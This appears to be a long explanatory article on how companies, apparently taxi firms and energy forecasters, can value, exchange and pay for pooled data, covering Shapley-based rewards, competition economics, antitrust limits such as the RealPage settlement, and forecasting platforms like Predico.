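Sim and colleagues propose a scheme that rewards contributors with better or worse models instead of money. The scheme can't make model quality proportional to Shapley values, because that can drive a member away. In their example, two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, which gives Shapley values of 5 and 3. If the first party receives the full model, worth 8, the second should receive one worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could achieve alone.

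They therefore set the value of contributor i's model to

r(i) = v(full pool) × (φ(i) / φ(max))^ρ

where φ(max) is the largest Shapley value in the pool and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. With ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. As ρ falls, the weaker models improve, and with ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model. In the example, the second party does at least as well as alone once ρ is below about 0.92.

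Keeping a group from leaving can require a much smaller ρ. The table applies the formula to the worked example, with accuracy as v. If A and B left together, each could have a forecast with an accuracy of 0.95.

| ρ | A's model | B's model | C's model | Would A and B leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | No |

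The scheme is stable here only when it gives three companies with very different logs almost the same forecast, so a company with better data gets a model that is barely better than the others'.

Sim and colleagues tested a similar case with synthetic data. One contributor's data covered the whole range of an input, and the other two contributors' data each covered a separate half. The three Shapley values were close (34.6, 29.2 and 30.8), so every contributor did better than it would have alone, even with ρ = 1. But ρ had to be smaller to keep the two contributors with half the range each from pairing up.

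They measure the value of data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, because contributors may not agree on a test set. For example, one hospital may care most about predictions for women and another about those for young patients. But less uncertainty doesn't always mean better predictions. In their tests on diabetes and house prices, a contributor's predictions got worse about 15% of the time. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps their scheme but measures contributions as ratios instead of differences, and proves adapted versions of the same guarantees.

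### Credit for joining early

Each company may prefer to wait until the pool has proved useful. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that early members deserve more because they take a greater risk and encourage others to follow.

Dividing each Shapley value by the company's joining time doesn't work, because a company that joins late can receive less than it could earn alone. Suppose two companies are each worth 0.2 alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one joins in the fifth period, its reward falls to 0.5/5 = 0.1.

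Chen and colleagues instead calculate a separate Shapley value for each period, using only the companies that have joined by then. A company that hasn't joined counts as working alone. A company's final reward is a weighted average of its values across the periods, and giving later periods more weight makes timing matter less. Their other method, which doesn't use periods, reduces a group's joint gain more the later its last member joined.

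Suppose A, B and C use the forecast themselves, as in the earlier table of gains, and C joins in the second of two equally weighted periods. In the first period, A and B split their gain of 1.00 equally and C gets nothing. In the second, A, B and C get their usual shares of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.17. On average, A gets 0.485, B gets 0.47 and C gets 0.085, so C loses half its reward by waiting.

With only two members, though, the company that joins on time loses as much as the one that joins late. In the example with two equal companies, the period-by-period method gives each 0.26 instead of 0.5, because neither can gain from pooling until the other arrives. If they then rescale the rewards to divide a fixed sum, each gets half, as it would if both had joined at the same time. The other method also gives them equal rewards.

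In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a contributor whose data were worth 10.6 on their own received less than one whose data were worth 9.4 if it joined at least two or three periods later, depending on the settings. It always received more than a contributor whose data were worth 5.5. The researchers excluded data such as stock prices, where recent observations predict better than old ones. This is partly true of ride logs too, so a log contributed two years ago may have earned its owner a bonus for joining early but lost much of its use for forecasting next week's demand.

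### Exchange without money

Some organisations can't sell data. Hospitals and universities often face restrictions on doing so, and *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) also gives the example of libraries and archives that would share manuscripts in return for access to a better joint model. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studies exchanges in which each participant gives each of the others all, some or none of its data.

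Whether companies join and stay may depend on two properties of the exchange, reciprocity and core stability. An exchange is reciprocal if each company receives as much as it contributes. A company receives the accuracy of its own forecast, and it contributes the credit its data earn in everyone's forecasts, including its own. The Shapley value can measure that credit. An exchange is core-stable if no group could give all its members better forecasts by exchanging data only among themselves. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because an exchange is reciprocal if nobody shares any data and core-stable if everybody shares all of it.

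In the worked example, sharing everything gives each company a forecast scoring 0.96. If the companies leave out harmful records, the Shapley values in each forecast are 0.283 for A, 0.218 for B and 0.458 for C. With three identical forecasts, each company's total credit is three times its value in one forecast.

| Company | Accuracy it receives | Credit it earns | Credit minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
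| A | 0.960 | 0.850 | −0.110 |
| B | 0.960 | 0.655 | −0.305 |
| C | 0.960 | 1.375 | +0.415 |

C contributes much more than it receives, and B does the opposite. The companies can make contributions match benefits for all three by giving B less data. The credit for B's log totals 0.437 in A's and C's forecasts, so the credit for their logs in B's forecast should also total 0.437, with about 0.04 for C's log and the rest for A's. If accuracy changes smoothly with the amount of data, B should therefore receive part of A's log and a little of C's.

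This exchange is also stable. A and C already have the best possible forecast, so no group can attract either of them, and B alone would score only 0.40. But B could have had a better forecast without leaving anyone worse off. The same waste occurs when model quality is the reward.

Akrami and colleagues prove that a fair and stable exchange always exists, provided that more data never make a forecast worse and accuracy changes continuously with the amount of data. But *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (2024), which uses a slightly different definition of stability, shows that a stable exchange under Shapley credit may deliver only about half of the greatest possible total benefit.

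The existence proof doesn't show how to find such an exchange. In November 2026, Akrami and Ray Chaudhury showed that the difficulty of finding one depends on how the data interact. When value is submodular, as with overlapping data, their algorithm finds an exchange that is exactly stable and as close to reciprocal as the participants want. Its computing time grows only moderately with the number of participants and the precision they want.

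The algorithm starts with all participants sharing all their data, which is stable, and then only reduces what they share. It takes participants one at a time and fixes what each one receives before cutting the data that goes to the rest. In any group that might leave, the member the algorithm dealt with first already receives from the pool all the data the group could offer, so it has no reason to leave.

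Because the companies' data overlap, when one company supplies less, the others' Shapley values never fall. The algorithm can therefore lower one participant's credit without pushing another's below its target.

Complementary data behave differently. If an airline shares fewer of its booking figures with a hotel, a third company's calendar of conferences may also become less useful to the hotel. The third company then loses credit too, so correcting one account can upset another. Akrami and Ray Chaudhury prove that with supermodular value, finding even an approximately fair and stable exchange is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The result holds even when the Shapley credits are easy to calculate. It concerns the worst case as the number of participants grows, so a handful of companies could still find an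 exchange by search.

Companies with complementary data can divide the proceeds of a sale by the Shapley value and stay together, but they may struggle to find a fair exchange. When their data overlap, they can find a fair exchange quickly but may have no stable way to divide the proceeds.

These models of exchange also assume that a better forecast for one company does not harm the others. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) drops this assumption for companies that could lose market share to one another.

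## What changes when the companies compete for the same customers?

Pooling can improve every company's forecast and still lower one company's profit. The value function counts only accuracy, so it ignores the customers a company loses when a rival's forecast improves. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, include this loss with a formula for market share:

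m(i) = P(i)^r / [ Σ P(j)^r + P₀ ]

P(i) is the accuracy of company i, taken as the chance that a customer who tries the company will buy from it. For a taxi company, this could be the chance that a car is close enough. The sum covers every company that might share data, P₀ is how strongly companies outside the group attract customers, and r sets how strongly customers respond to accuracy. Company i's profit is m(i) × P(i).

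In the worked example, where A drives by day, B by night and C round the clock, pooling raises every forecast to 0.96. With r = 1 and no outside companies, the profits change as follows:

| Company | Accuracy alone | Profit alone | Accuracy in the pool | Profit in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.139 | 0.96 | 0.320 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.089 | 0.96 | 0.320 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.96 | 0.320 |

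C's forecast improves, but its profit falls by 29% because its market share drops from a half to a third. The earlier calculation, for companies that use the forecast themselves, gave C a gain of 0.06. Total profit still rises, from 0.68 to 0.96, so A and B could compensate C and still be better off. To work out how much to pay, the companies would need a value function based on profit.

### Telling rivals about demand

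Economists studied a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. Each company has a private estimate of demand and decides whether to reveal it before the companies compete. Whether it should reveal the estimate depends partly on whether the companies compete by choosing prices or quantities, such as the number of taxis on the road.

*Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) covers companies that choose quantities and face the same uncertain demand. Gal-Or proved that the only equilibrium is for nobody to share anything, however closely the companies' estimates agree. If one company knows that tomorrow will be busy and its rival doesn't, the rival will send out too few taxis, and the informed company can serve the passengers left over. It would lose this advantage by sharing what it knows. On a quiet day the informed company would prefer its rival to know, so that the rival sent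 out fewer taxis, but less money is at stake on quiet days.

The result can reverse when companies set prices for differentiated services. Stadler (2012), in *Simultaneous Signaling in Markets with Private Demand Information*, summarises earlier work, including a 1984 paper by Xavier Vives, which found that such companies gain by sharing what they know about demand. A rival that doesn't know a day will be busy will charge too little and take customers from the informed company. If the rival does know, it raises its price, and the informed company can charge more too.

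An invented example shows both cases. The demand level is equally likely to be 90 or 150. Company 1 knows which it is, and company 2 knows only the average. The companies have no costs. In the quantity case, the fare is the demand level minus total rides. In the price case, each company's rides equal the demand level minus twice its own fare plus its rival's fare. The customers' column shows consumer surplus, which is what the rides are worth to customers minus what they pay.

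| Companies choose | Company 1's information | Company 1's profit | Company 2's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Kept private | 1,825 | 1,600 | 3,313 |
| Quantities | Shared | 1,700 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Prices | Kept private | 3,313 | 3,200 | 7,131 |
| Prices | Shared | 3,400 | 3,400 | 6,800 |

When the companies choose quantities, sharing raises the total number of rides from 95 to 100 on a busy day and lowers it from 65 to 60 on a quiet one. Customers gain overall because the extra rides on busy days are worth more to them than the rides they lose on quiet days. When the companies set prices instead, sharing makes fares follow demand more closely, so customers pay the most on the days when they most want to travel. Customers lose 331, more than the 288 the companies gain between them.

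### One theory for both cases

Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, brought nearly all the earlier models into one. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a survey of this research, explain his published 1996 version through two effects of disclosing information:

- Rivals learn more about their own demand. This raises the disclosing company's expected profit if the companies set prices, and lowers it if they choose quantities.
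- Rivals learn more about the disclosing company's demand. This raises its expected profit in both cases.

The second effect is on how rivals respond when a company reveals that demand from its own customers will be unusually high. A rival that sets prices expects the company to charge more, so it raises its own price. A rival that chooses quantities expects the company to send out more taxis, so it sends out fewer. Either response helps the company when its demand is highest.

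The outcome therefore depends on whether the information is about common demand or only the company's own demand. A forecast for the whole city is about common demand, so both effects apply, and the first outweighs the second for companies that choose quantities. If a company's records reveal only the demand of its own regular customers, the first effect disappears and disclosure is profitable.

Companies can also agree to share only with those that share in return, as the members of a pool do. Each then gains its rivals' information as well as giving up its own. For companies with common demand, Currarini and Feri report that sharing among all n of them pays if

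ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

When companies choose quantities, ε/δ measures how much a rival's extra ride lowers a company's fare, compared with an extra ride of its own. It is 1 if customers see no difference between the companies. The limit is 0.67 for two companies, so two with fairly distinct services would agree to share even though neither would disclose anything alone. For 16 companies the limit is 0.12, which few taxi companies in one city could meet. When companies set prices for competing services, ε is negative, so the condition always holds.

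A smaller group may still share. If two companies' estimates have errors in common, exchanging the estimates helps both predict what the remaining companies believe and will do, while the remaining companies learn nothing. Currarini and Feri found that pairs can gain this way even if their services are identical, and that they gain more when more companies are left out. Estimates from taxi logs could plausibly have common errors, because the logs can all contain the same spike from one concert.

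These results assume honest reports. Stadler considered two companies that each know their own demand and can send each other messages that nobody can check. Each would report the highest possible demand to persuade the other to raise its price or cut its output, so neither would believe the messages. This lie benefits a company by changing its rival's behaviour, rather than by increasing its share of the credit as replication does. Ride records are easier to verify than a claim about tomorrow's demand, so a pool that can audit its members' logs is less exposed to such lies.

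### Sharing training data

Records can also make a company more efficient, by reducing empty driving, for example. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model this with a taxi market as their running example. Each company trains a model on its records, and the cost of providing a kilometre of service falls as the number of records n grows:

cost = a + b / n^β

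The parameter a is the cost a company would have with a perfect model. The exponent β is lower for harder tasks, where costs keep falling noticeably as records accumulate. γ measures how similar the services are, from 0 for unrelated to nearly 1 for almost identical.

Two companies with n₁ and n₂ records decide whether to share everything or nothing. If they choose quantities, company 1 gains from sharing when

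(2 − γ) × [ n₁^(−β) − (n₁ + n₂)^(−β) ] > γ × [ n₂^(−β) − n₁^(−β) ]

The left bracket is proportional to the fall in company 1's cost, and the right bracket to its current cost advantage over company 2, which sharing would eliminate. A company with no such advantage always gains. A larger company gains only if its rival contributes enough data. The table shows the smallest share of the combined records the rival must hold.

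| Similarity γ | Difficulty β | Companies choose quantities | Companies set prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (easier) | 33% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (harder) | 31% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 1 (easier) | 40% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 (harder) | 39% | 46% |

Pooling is more attractive when the services are less alike and the task is harder. In these examples, similarity matters much more than difficulty. Price competition raises the requirement for pooling because it is fiercer, so a company loses more by giving up a cost advantage. This differs from the earlier finding that companies that set prices like to share, because the information has a different effect here. A rival that knows demand is high raises its price, while a rival with lower costs cuts its price.

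If the companies can share part of their data, Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the companies bargain to maximize the product of their gains. The smaller company then shares everything, and the larger shares only a fraction. By their approximate formula, a company with three quarters of the records shares about 4% of its own records when γ is 0.9 and β is 1, and about 7% when γ is 0.5 instead. Companies with equal amounts of data share everything in both cases.

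Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated negotiations among three or four companies, in which the company with the most data proposed a group first. The groups that formed were smaller on average when the companies' services were more alike or the task was easier.

The model assumes that all records come from the same population, so companies' data differ only in quantity. It therefore leaves out how different kinds of data can complement each other. A night-time company with few rides might be a much better partner for a large daytime company than these thresholds suggest.

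### Sharing against a larger rival

Smaller companies may have more reason to cooperate if they all face a dominant one. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Coopetition against an Amazon*, study companies that try to predict a consumer's tastes while competing with an outsider that has more and better data. In their model, the companies share more when the outsider is stronger under some conditions, and less under others.

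Under the market-share formula, competition from outside companies can give two companies a reason to share more data. Suppose a company with n records has an accuracy of n/(n + 100). Company 1 has 300 records and an accuracy of 0.75, company 2 has 100 records and an accuracy of 0.50, and pooling their records gives both an accuracy of 0.80. With r = 1 and no outside companies, sharing everything cuts company 1's profit from 0.45 to 0.40 because it loses customers to company 2. But if outside companies hold more than about 51% of the market, company 1 gains from sharing everything because the two companies win enough customers from the outsiders.

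### A contract that keeps market shares in balance

Colin-Mourre and colleagues look for a way to share data that benefits every company even without outsiders. They show that one exists whenever every company could still receive more data. They prefer the equal-gain contract, which raises every company's profit by the same percentage.

Each company sends its records to a trusted party, which returns a different amount to each. The company with the most records receives everyone else's. The others receive just enough to raise their accuracy by the same percentage as the largest company's:

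new accuracy of i = P(i) × P(all records) / P(largest company's records)

In the example, company 1's accuracy rises by 6.7%, from 0.75 to 0.80. Company 2's must therefore rise by the same proportion, from 0.50 to 0.533, which takes about 14 of company 1's 300 records. The companies keep their market shares of 60% and 40%, and each company's profit rises by 6.7%.

A company may be tempted to declare fewer records than it has, since it can still train on the ones it hides. The table shows whether each company would gain by doing this.

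| Arrangement | Company 1's profit | Company 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Sharing everything | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Equal-gain contract, both honest | 0.480 | 0.213 |
| Company 1 declares 200 of its 300 records | 0.470 | 0.232 |
| Company 2 declares 80 of its 100 records | 0.478 | 0.206 |

If company 2 hides 20 records, it gets back about 8 instead of 14, and the missing 20 barely affect company 1. Hiding records also hurts company 1. It appears smaller, so company 2's records seem to help it more, and the contract gives company 2 about 29 records to match that benefit. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that honesty is always best if each extra record improves accuracy by less than the one before. A company can't gain by declaring more records than it has, because it must hand over every record it declares.

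They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. A model predicted which of 100 types of hotel a customer had booked, and a prediction counted as correct if the right type was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. The researchers divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies, in shares that ranged from nearly equal to very unequal. Profits rose by 8% to 68%. The gain was smallest for two unequal companies with the easiest task and largest for many similar companies with the hardest.

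The gains also grew with the number of companies, but that is partly an artefact of fixing the total amount of data, which made the datasets smaller and more equal as companies were added. The accuracy curve didn't quite meet the condition in the proof, so the researchers searched for cases where a company could gain by lying. A company lying alone gained at most 0.04%, and when two lied at once, neither gained more than 1.4%.

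These profits are calculated from the market-share formula, not measured from real customers. The contract also requires the companies to know how accuracy depends on the number of records, which means training many models. Like Tsoy and Konstantinov, the researchers assume that the companies' data differ only in the number of records. Equal percentage gains also give the leader more in absolute terms. In the example, company 1 gains 0.030 and company 2 gains 0.013, whereas full sharing would have doubled company 2's profit and given its customers a better service. A contract designed to keep rivals' relative market shares fixed might also attract the attention of a competition authority.

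### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals can tell one another, even if they set their prices separately. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, apply this prohibition to exchanges of information, including those through a shared platform or pricing algorithm. Exchanging future prices is among the most serious cases. Old data, and data aggregated so that nobody can identify individual companies, are less likely to cause problems, but the guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless.

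American companies have less official guidance. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC named data sharing and algorithmic pricing as possible subjects. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

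The underlying law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, still applies, and the best-known recent case involves a forecasting tool that used pooled data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), it collected rental applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy figures from competing landlords. The software based its recommendations on predictions of how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a unit and whether current tenants would renew.

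The department alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their pricing. RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of liability. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved the settlement.

Its terms distinguish between using data to train a model and using data when the model recommends a rent:

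- When recommending a rent, the software generally can't use other owners' non-public data.
- In training, it can use other owners' data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force.
- The existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data can't distinguish areas within the country at all.

The restrictions cover more than rents. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines sensitive information to include applications, visits by prospective tenants and occupancy, because they could help predict future demand. Hourly ride counts for each taxi company are similar information.

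A taxi pool under equivalent terms could not train on last month's rides or forecast demand for Chicago separately, so it would be useless for sending drivers to the right streets. But the terms apply to RealPage, and the department says that suitable limits depend on the industry and how companies use the data. Its guiding principle is that companies should not set prices using insights from rivals' private data. A pool that only directs taxis, in a city that fixes fares, probably carries less risk than one whose forecast feeds a pricing tool. Even then, companies that jointly learned when to keep taxis off the road could reduce competition without changing fares. The settlement limits only the use of rivals' non-public data, so those limits would not cover Chicago's published logs.

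A later agreement, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge, filed in July, is stricter about training. Willow Bridge agrees not to pool rents, discounts or occupancy figures from properties with different owners to train its own pricing software, however old the data are. It may still use other software that meets the terms RealPage agreed to.

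Private lawsuits add to the risk. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes a July ruling by a federal appeals court that revived a case against competing Atlantic City hotels. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current private data on prices and occupancy to one platform, knew that their rivals were doing the same, and followed the platform's price recommendations at a very high rate. The court held only that these allegations, if true, would be enough for a claim. In September, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, advised companies to find out what data their pricing tools use, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' private information.

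## How are shares turned into payments in working forecasting markets?

Before a Shapley value measured in accuracy can be turned into a payment, someone has to decide how much money a better forecast is worth. The earlier examples didn't need this step because the buyer had already agreed to pay $100,000. Working markets set the value in several ways, and the market with the best-documented results no longer bases payments on Shapley values.

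### Paying for a smaller error

Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2021), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, designed a platform where a company that wants a better forecast pays others for the use of their data. It works as follows:

1. The buyer chooses a type of regression model and a loss function, which measures error (average squared error, for example). It submits its own data and states how much it will pay for each unit by which the loss falls, per data point.
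2. Sellers submit variables that might help.
3. The platform discards variables that don't improve the forecast. It then fits one model to the buyer's data alone and another to everyone's.
4. The buyer pays

payment = number of data points × (loss with own data − loss with pooled data) × price

5. The platform divides the payment in proportion to the Shapley values of the sellers' variables.

Suppose a hotel wants to forecast its bookings over 100 days and offers €1 per day for each unit by which the forecast loss falls. Its own model has a loss of 10. An airline's passenger counts would lower this to 8, a conference organiser's calendar would lower it to 8.5, and both together would lower it to 7. With both, the loss falls by 3 units, so the hotel pays 3 × €1 × 100 days = €300.

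| How the platform measures contribution | Airline | Organiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | €175 | €125 | €300 |
| What each adds after the other | €150 | €100 | €250 |
| What each adds to the hotel's data alone | €200 | €150 | €350 |

The last two rows show two versions of leave-one-out that Pinson and colleagues consider. Because the sellers' data overlap, one version leaves €50 undistributed and the other allocates €50 more than the hotel pays. All three rules give the same payments if the variables are independent, the model is linear and the loss is squared error.

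Every coalition in this calculation includes the hotel's own data, so the baseline has to be the hotel's own forecast. In the taxi example, the companies' shares changed with the choice of baseline.

The design assumes that sellers will accept any payment, which gives the buyer a reason to name a low price. If the hotel offered one cent instead of €1, it would get the same forecast for €3. The marketplace that Agarwal and colleagues proposed discourages this by adding noise to the sellers' data when a buyer bids less than the market price.

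A model usually fits past records better than it predicts new ones, so Pinson and colleagues run one market for fitting the model and another for using it. They compare this to electricity trading, where a balancing market follows the day-ahead market and corrects for what happened. When the hotel uses the model, the platform compares the hotel's own forecast and the pooled one with each day's bookings. If the loss one day is 9 for the hotel's own forecast and 12 for the pooled one, the formula gives a payment of −€3, so the sellers would owe the hotel €3. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that sellers won't lose money in this market, although Pinson and colleagues state that they never do, as in the first market. They suggest counting negative contributions as zero, but the shares may then no longer add up to the whole payment.

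### Why electricity came first

Electricity companies can put a price on forecast errors more easily than most companies can. *Budget-constrained Collaborative Renewable Energy Forecasting Market* (Gonçalves, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes wind farm operators that want better forecasts to reduce the penalties they pay when their output differs from their schedule. Grid operators also pay to correct imbalances between supply and demand. A buyer that knows these costs can work out how much to offer for a more accurate forecast.

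The data also have many owners, and sharing may benefit only some of them. A wind farm gains from the records of farms upwind, but those farms may gain nothing and so need another reason to share.

### Predico

Predico is an online platform where forecasters compete to predict wind and solar output. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, developed it and tested it with Elia, the company that runs Belgium's electricity grid. Predico grew out of a 2021 prototype that used live data from some wind and solar farms to improve forecasts for other farms, according to INESC TEC's *The platform that seeks to revolutionise the forecasting of energy production*. Participants in Predico submit finished forecasts instead, so they keep their data and methods private.

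Elia pays for the Belgian contests and receives the combined forecast. For each quarter of an hour, forecasters submit a middle estimate that output is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a low and a high estimate that output should fall between 80% of the time. According to Predico's *Our forecasting models*, the platform removes abnormal submissions and averages the rest, giving more weight to forecasters who were more accurate over the previous five days.

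At first, Predico's *Participation Rulebook* divided half of the money by accuracy rank and half by each forecaster's contribution to the combined forecast, which the platform would measure with Shapley values or a similar method. In June 2025 the operators replaced this with payment by rank alone. Predico's *Evaluation* explains that the new scheme should reduce the effect of lucky days and reward regular participation, but it doesn't give a reason for dropping the contribution payments. The platform still uses Shapley values to study which inputs are most useful.

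Predico's *Elia Program* sets a fixed prize of €7,000 a month for each quantity to be forecast, such as the output of a group of wind farms. Four contests share it equally, one for the middle estimate and one for the range, each at two time horizons. The middle-estimate contests use root-mean-square error (RMSE) and divide their €1,750 as follows:

| Prize | Total | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly ranks 1 to 5 | €775 | €280, €180, €125, €100 and €90 |
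| Monthly ranks 6 to 10 | €350 | €70 each |
| Monthly rank 11 | €25 | One forecaster |
| Daily ranks 1 to 5 | €500 | 40%, 27%, 18%, 10% and 5% of each day's part |
| Smallest peak error | €100 | One of the monthly top five |

A forecaster who misses more than five days in a month can't win the monthly prizes. For each missed day, the platform assigns a score worse than those of about three quarters of the other forecasters.

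### Rank or contribution?

Payment by rank is easy to check and requires no extra training, but it can underpay a forecaster whose errors differ from everyone else's. Suppose A and B use the same weather service, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and each has an error variance of 1. C uses another method and is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.2, but its errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The platform averages the forecasts with equal weights. Without any forecasters, the error variance would be 2.

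| Forecaster | Variance of its own error | Variance of the combined error without it | Shapley share | Share by daily rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.55 | 31% | 39% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.55 | 31% | 39% |
| C | 1.2 | 0.95 | 38% | 21% |

With all three forecasters, the variance is 0.56. Losing C would raise it by 70%, while losing A or B would make almost no difference. C earns the largest Shapley share but the smallest prize. The last column assumes that C always comes third, A and B alternate in first place, and the platform rescales the daily percentages because there are only three forecasters.

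Payment by rank also leaves the contest open to replication. A forecaster with two accounts could submit nearly the same forecast from each and take two places in the ranking, so the rules allow only one account per person or organisation.

The fixed prize also changes who bears the risk. Elia pays €7,000 a month whether the combined forecast is much better than its own or no better at all. In a regression market, the buyer pays nothing if the forecast doesn't improve, so the sellers aren't paid for the data they supplied.

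*A market for trading forecasts* proposes another way to pay for forecasts, in which each seller submits a forecast along with a wager. The buyer receives a combined forecast before the event, and the sellers receive their payoffs afterwards.

### What a year of Predico achieved

Carstens, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Forecasting Platform*, report results from Predico's first year of day-ahead forecasts of Belgian offshore wind and solar power. The RMSE of Predico's combined forecast was 6% to 8% lower than that of the forecasts already in operational use. Its mean Winkler interval score for the predicted range improved by 7% to 14%. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty whenever the true output falls outside it, so lower is better.

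The researchers work for Elia and INESC TEC, which developed and tested the platform. Their comparison shows that forecasts bought through an open contest can be better than the usual supply. It doesn't show how much the payment rule contributed, because averaging several forecasts usually lowers the error under any payment rule. Testing the rule would require a similar group of forecasters paid under a different one.

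Other buyers now use the same rank-based scheme. Predico's *50Hertz Program* offers €7,000 a month for forecasts of total wind output in the grid operator 50Hertz's area of eastern Germany, and the same amount for forecasts of total solar output there. According to Predico's *Vocabulary*, the energy company EDP uses the platform to forecast how much balancing energy Spain's grid operator will call on, and at what price. These quantities are a little closer to customer demand because they depend on the decisions of producers and consumers as well as on the weather.

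### Should the price reflect the seller's costs?

A Shapley payment does not depend on what the data cost the seller. Suppose the conference organiser spends €110 preparing its calendar for the hotel. The Shapley payment of €125 covers this, so the organiser sells. But once the hotel has the airline's data, the calendar reduces the loss by only one unit, which is worth €100 to the hotel, €10 less than the calendar cost to prepare.

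A platform could ask sellers for their costs and buy only data that are worth more than they cost, but sellers might misstate their costs. Fan and colleagues study a platform that can take any amount of data from each seller and chooses the amounts that maximise the buyer's benefit minus the reported costs. If one seller exaggerates its cost, the platform takes less of its data and may take more from the others. Under leave-one-out, the extra accuracy from the others' data can raise the first seller's payment, while the others bear the cost of supplying more data. Shapley payments also depend on the reported costs, so they too can reward misreporting.

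In a simulation of Shapley payments with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 8. This raised the combined burden of forecast error and data costs by 8% compared with honest reports.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, a standard tool of auction theory, removes this incentive by paying each seller the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else. Suppose the airline's data cost €60 to supply and the organiser's cost €40, and the hotel takes all of a dataset or none. With the organiser, the hotel's benefit minus the airline's cost is €300 − €60 = €240. Without the organiser, it is €200 − €60 = €140, so the organiser receives €100. The airline likewise receives €150. Each payment equals what the seller's data adds to the hotel's benefit when the hotel already has the other dataset. The organiser's reported cost affects whether it makes a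 sale but not how much it receives for one, so exaggerating could only lose it the sale and its €60 profit.

VCG can make a buyer pay more than the data are worth when datasets are complementary. If neither dataset helped the hotel alone but the two together were worth €300, the airline would receive €260 and the organiser €240, so the hotel would pay €500 for a benefit of €300. Fan and colleagues can guarantee that buyers don't lose money when data overlap, but have no solution for complementary data. They also prove that if the buyer's benefit is private as well, no payment rule can always achieve the best trades while giving everyone a reason to be honest, leaving nobody worse off and covering its own costs.

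### Letting sellers name their prices

In the market that Gonçalves and colleagues propose, sellers set a price for each variable, and the buyer states how large an improvement it requires at each total price. For each of a range of budgets, the platform fits a model using the most helpful variables that fit within the budget, and estimates the improvement from past data. Among the budgets that meet the buyer's requirement, it chooses the one with the largest improvement, or the smallest budget if several tie. A seller receives its asking price if the chosen model uses its variable, and nothing otherwise.

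The first test used invented data, in which eight useful variables were for sale at 10 or 11 cents each. A buyer with 50 cents could afford at most five, and the method gave priority to the most useful. On real wind power data, the market's forecasts had an average RMSE more than 10% lower than those based only on the buyer's own data.

The researchers prove that a seller can't earn more by adding noise to its data, but it can still charge more than its costs. In the hotel example, the organiser could charge up to €100 for a calendar that costs it €40 to supply. Competition limits such prices only if another seller has similar data.

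When sellers do have similar data, competition can push prices far below the Shapley payments. Taxi companies A and B in the first invented city had interchangeable logs, and each earned about $38,600 of the $100,000 under the Shapley value. If each named a price, they could undercut each other until the winner earned little more than the cost of sending a file, even though the forecast would be poor without at least one of the logs.

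Shapley shares based on accuracy leave out the harm a seller may expect if its data help a competitor, but asking prices can include it. Gonçalves and colleagues describe an earlier design in which sellers can set their prices this way. A taxi company with a strong position, for example, could ask for enough to make up for the customers it expects to lose.

### From wind power to customer demand

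A contest like Predico's needs results that the participants can't alter. Elia's contests use measured output, and those for 50Hertz use a public European register. Both allow for corrections and fix the scores early in the following month. Taxi pools could get such results only where a regulator collects ride records, as in Chicago.

The buyer should also be neutral. Elia doesn't compete with the forecasters it pays, but a taxi company buying its rivals' forecasts would be competing with them for passengers. A city government or an airport could fund the contest instead.

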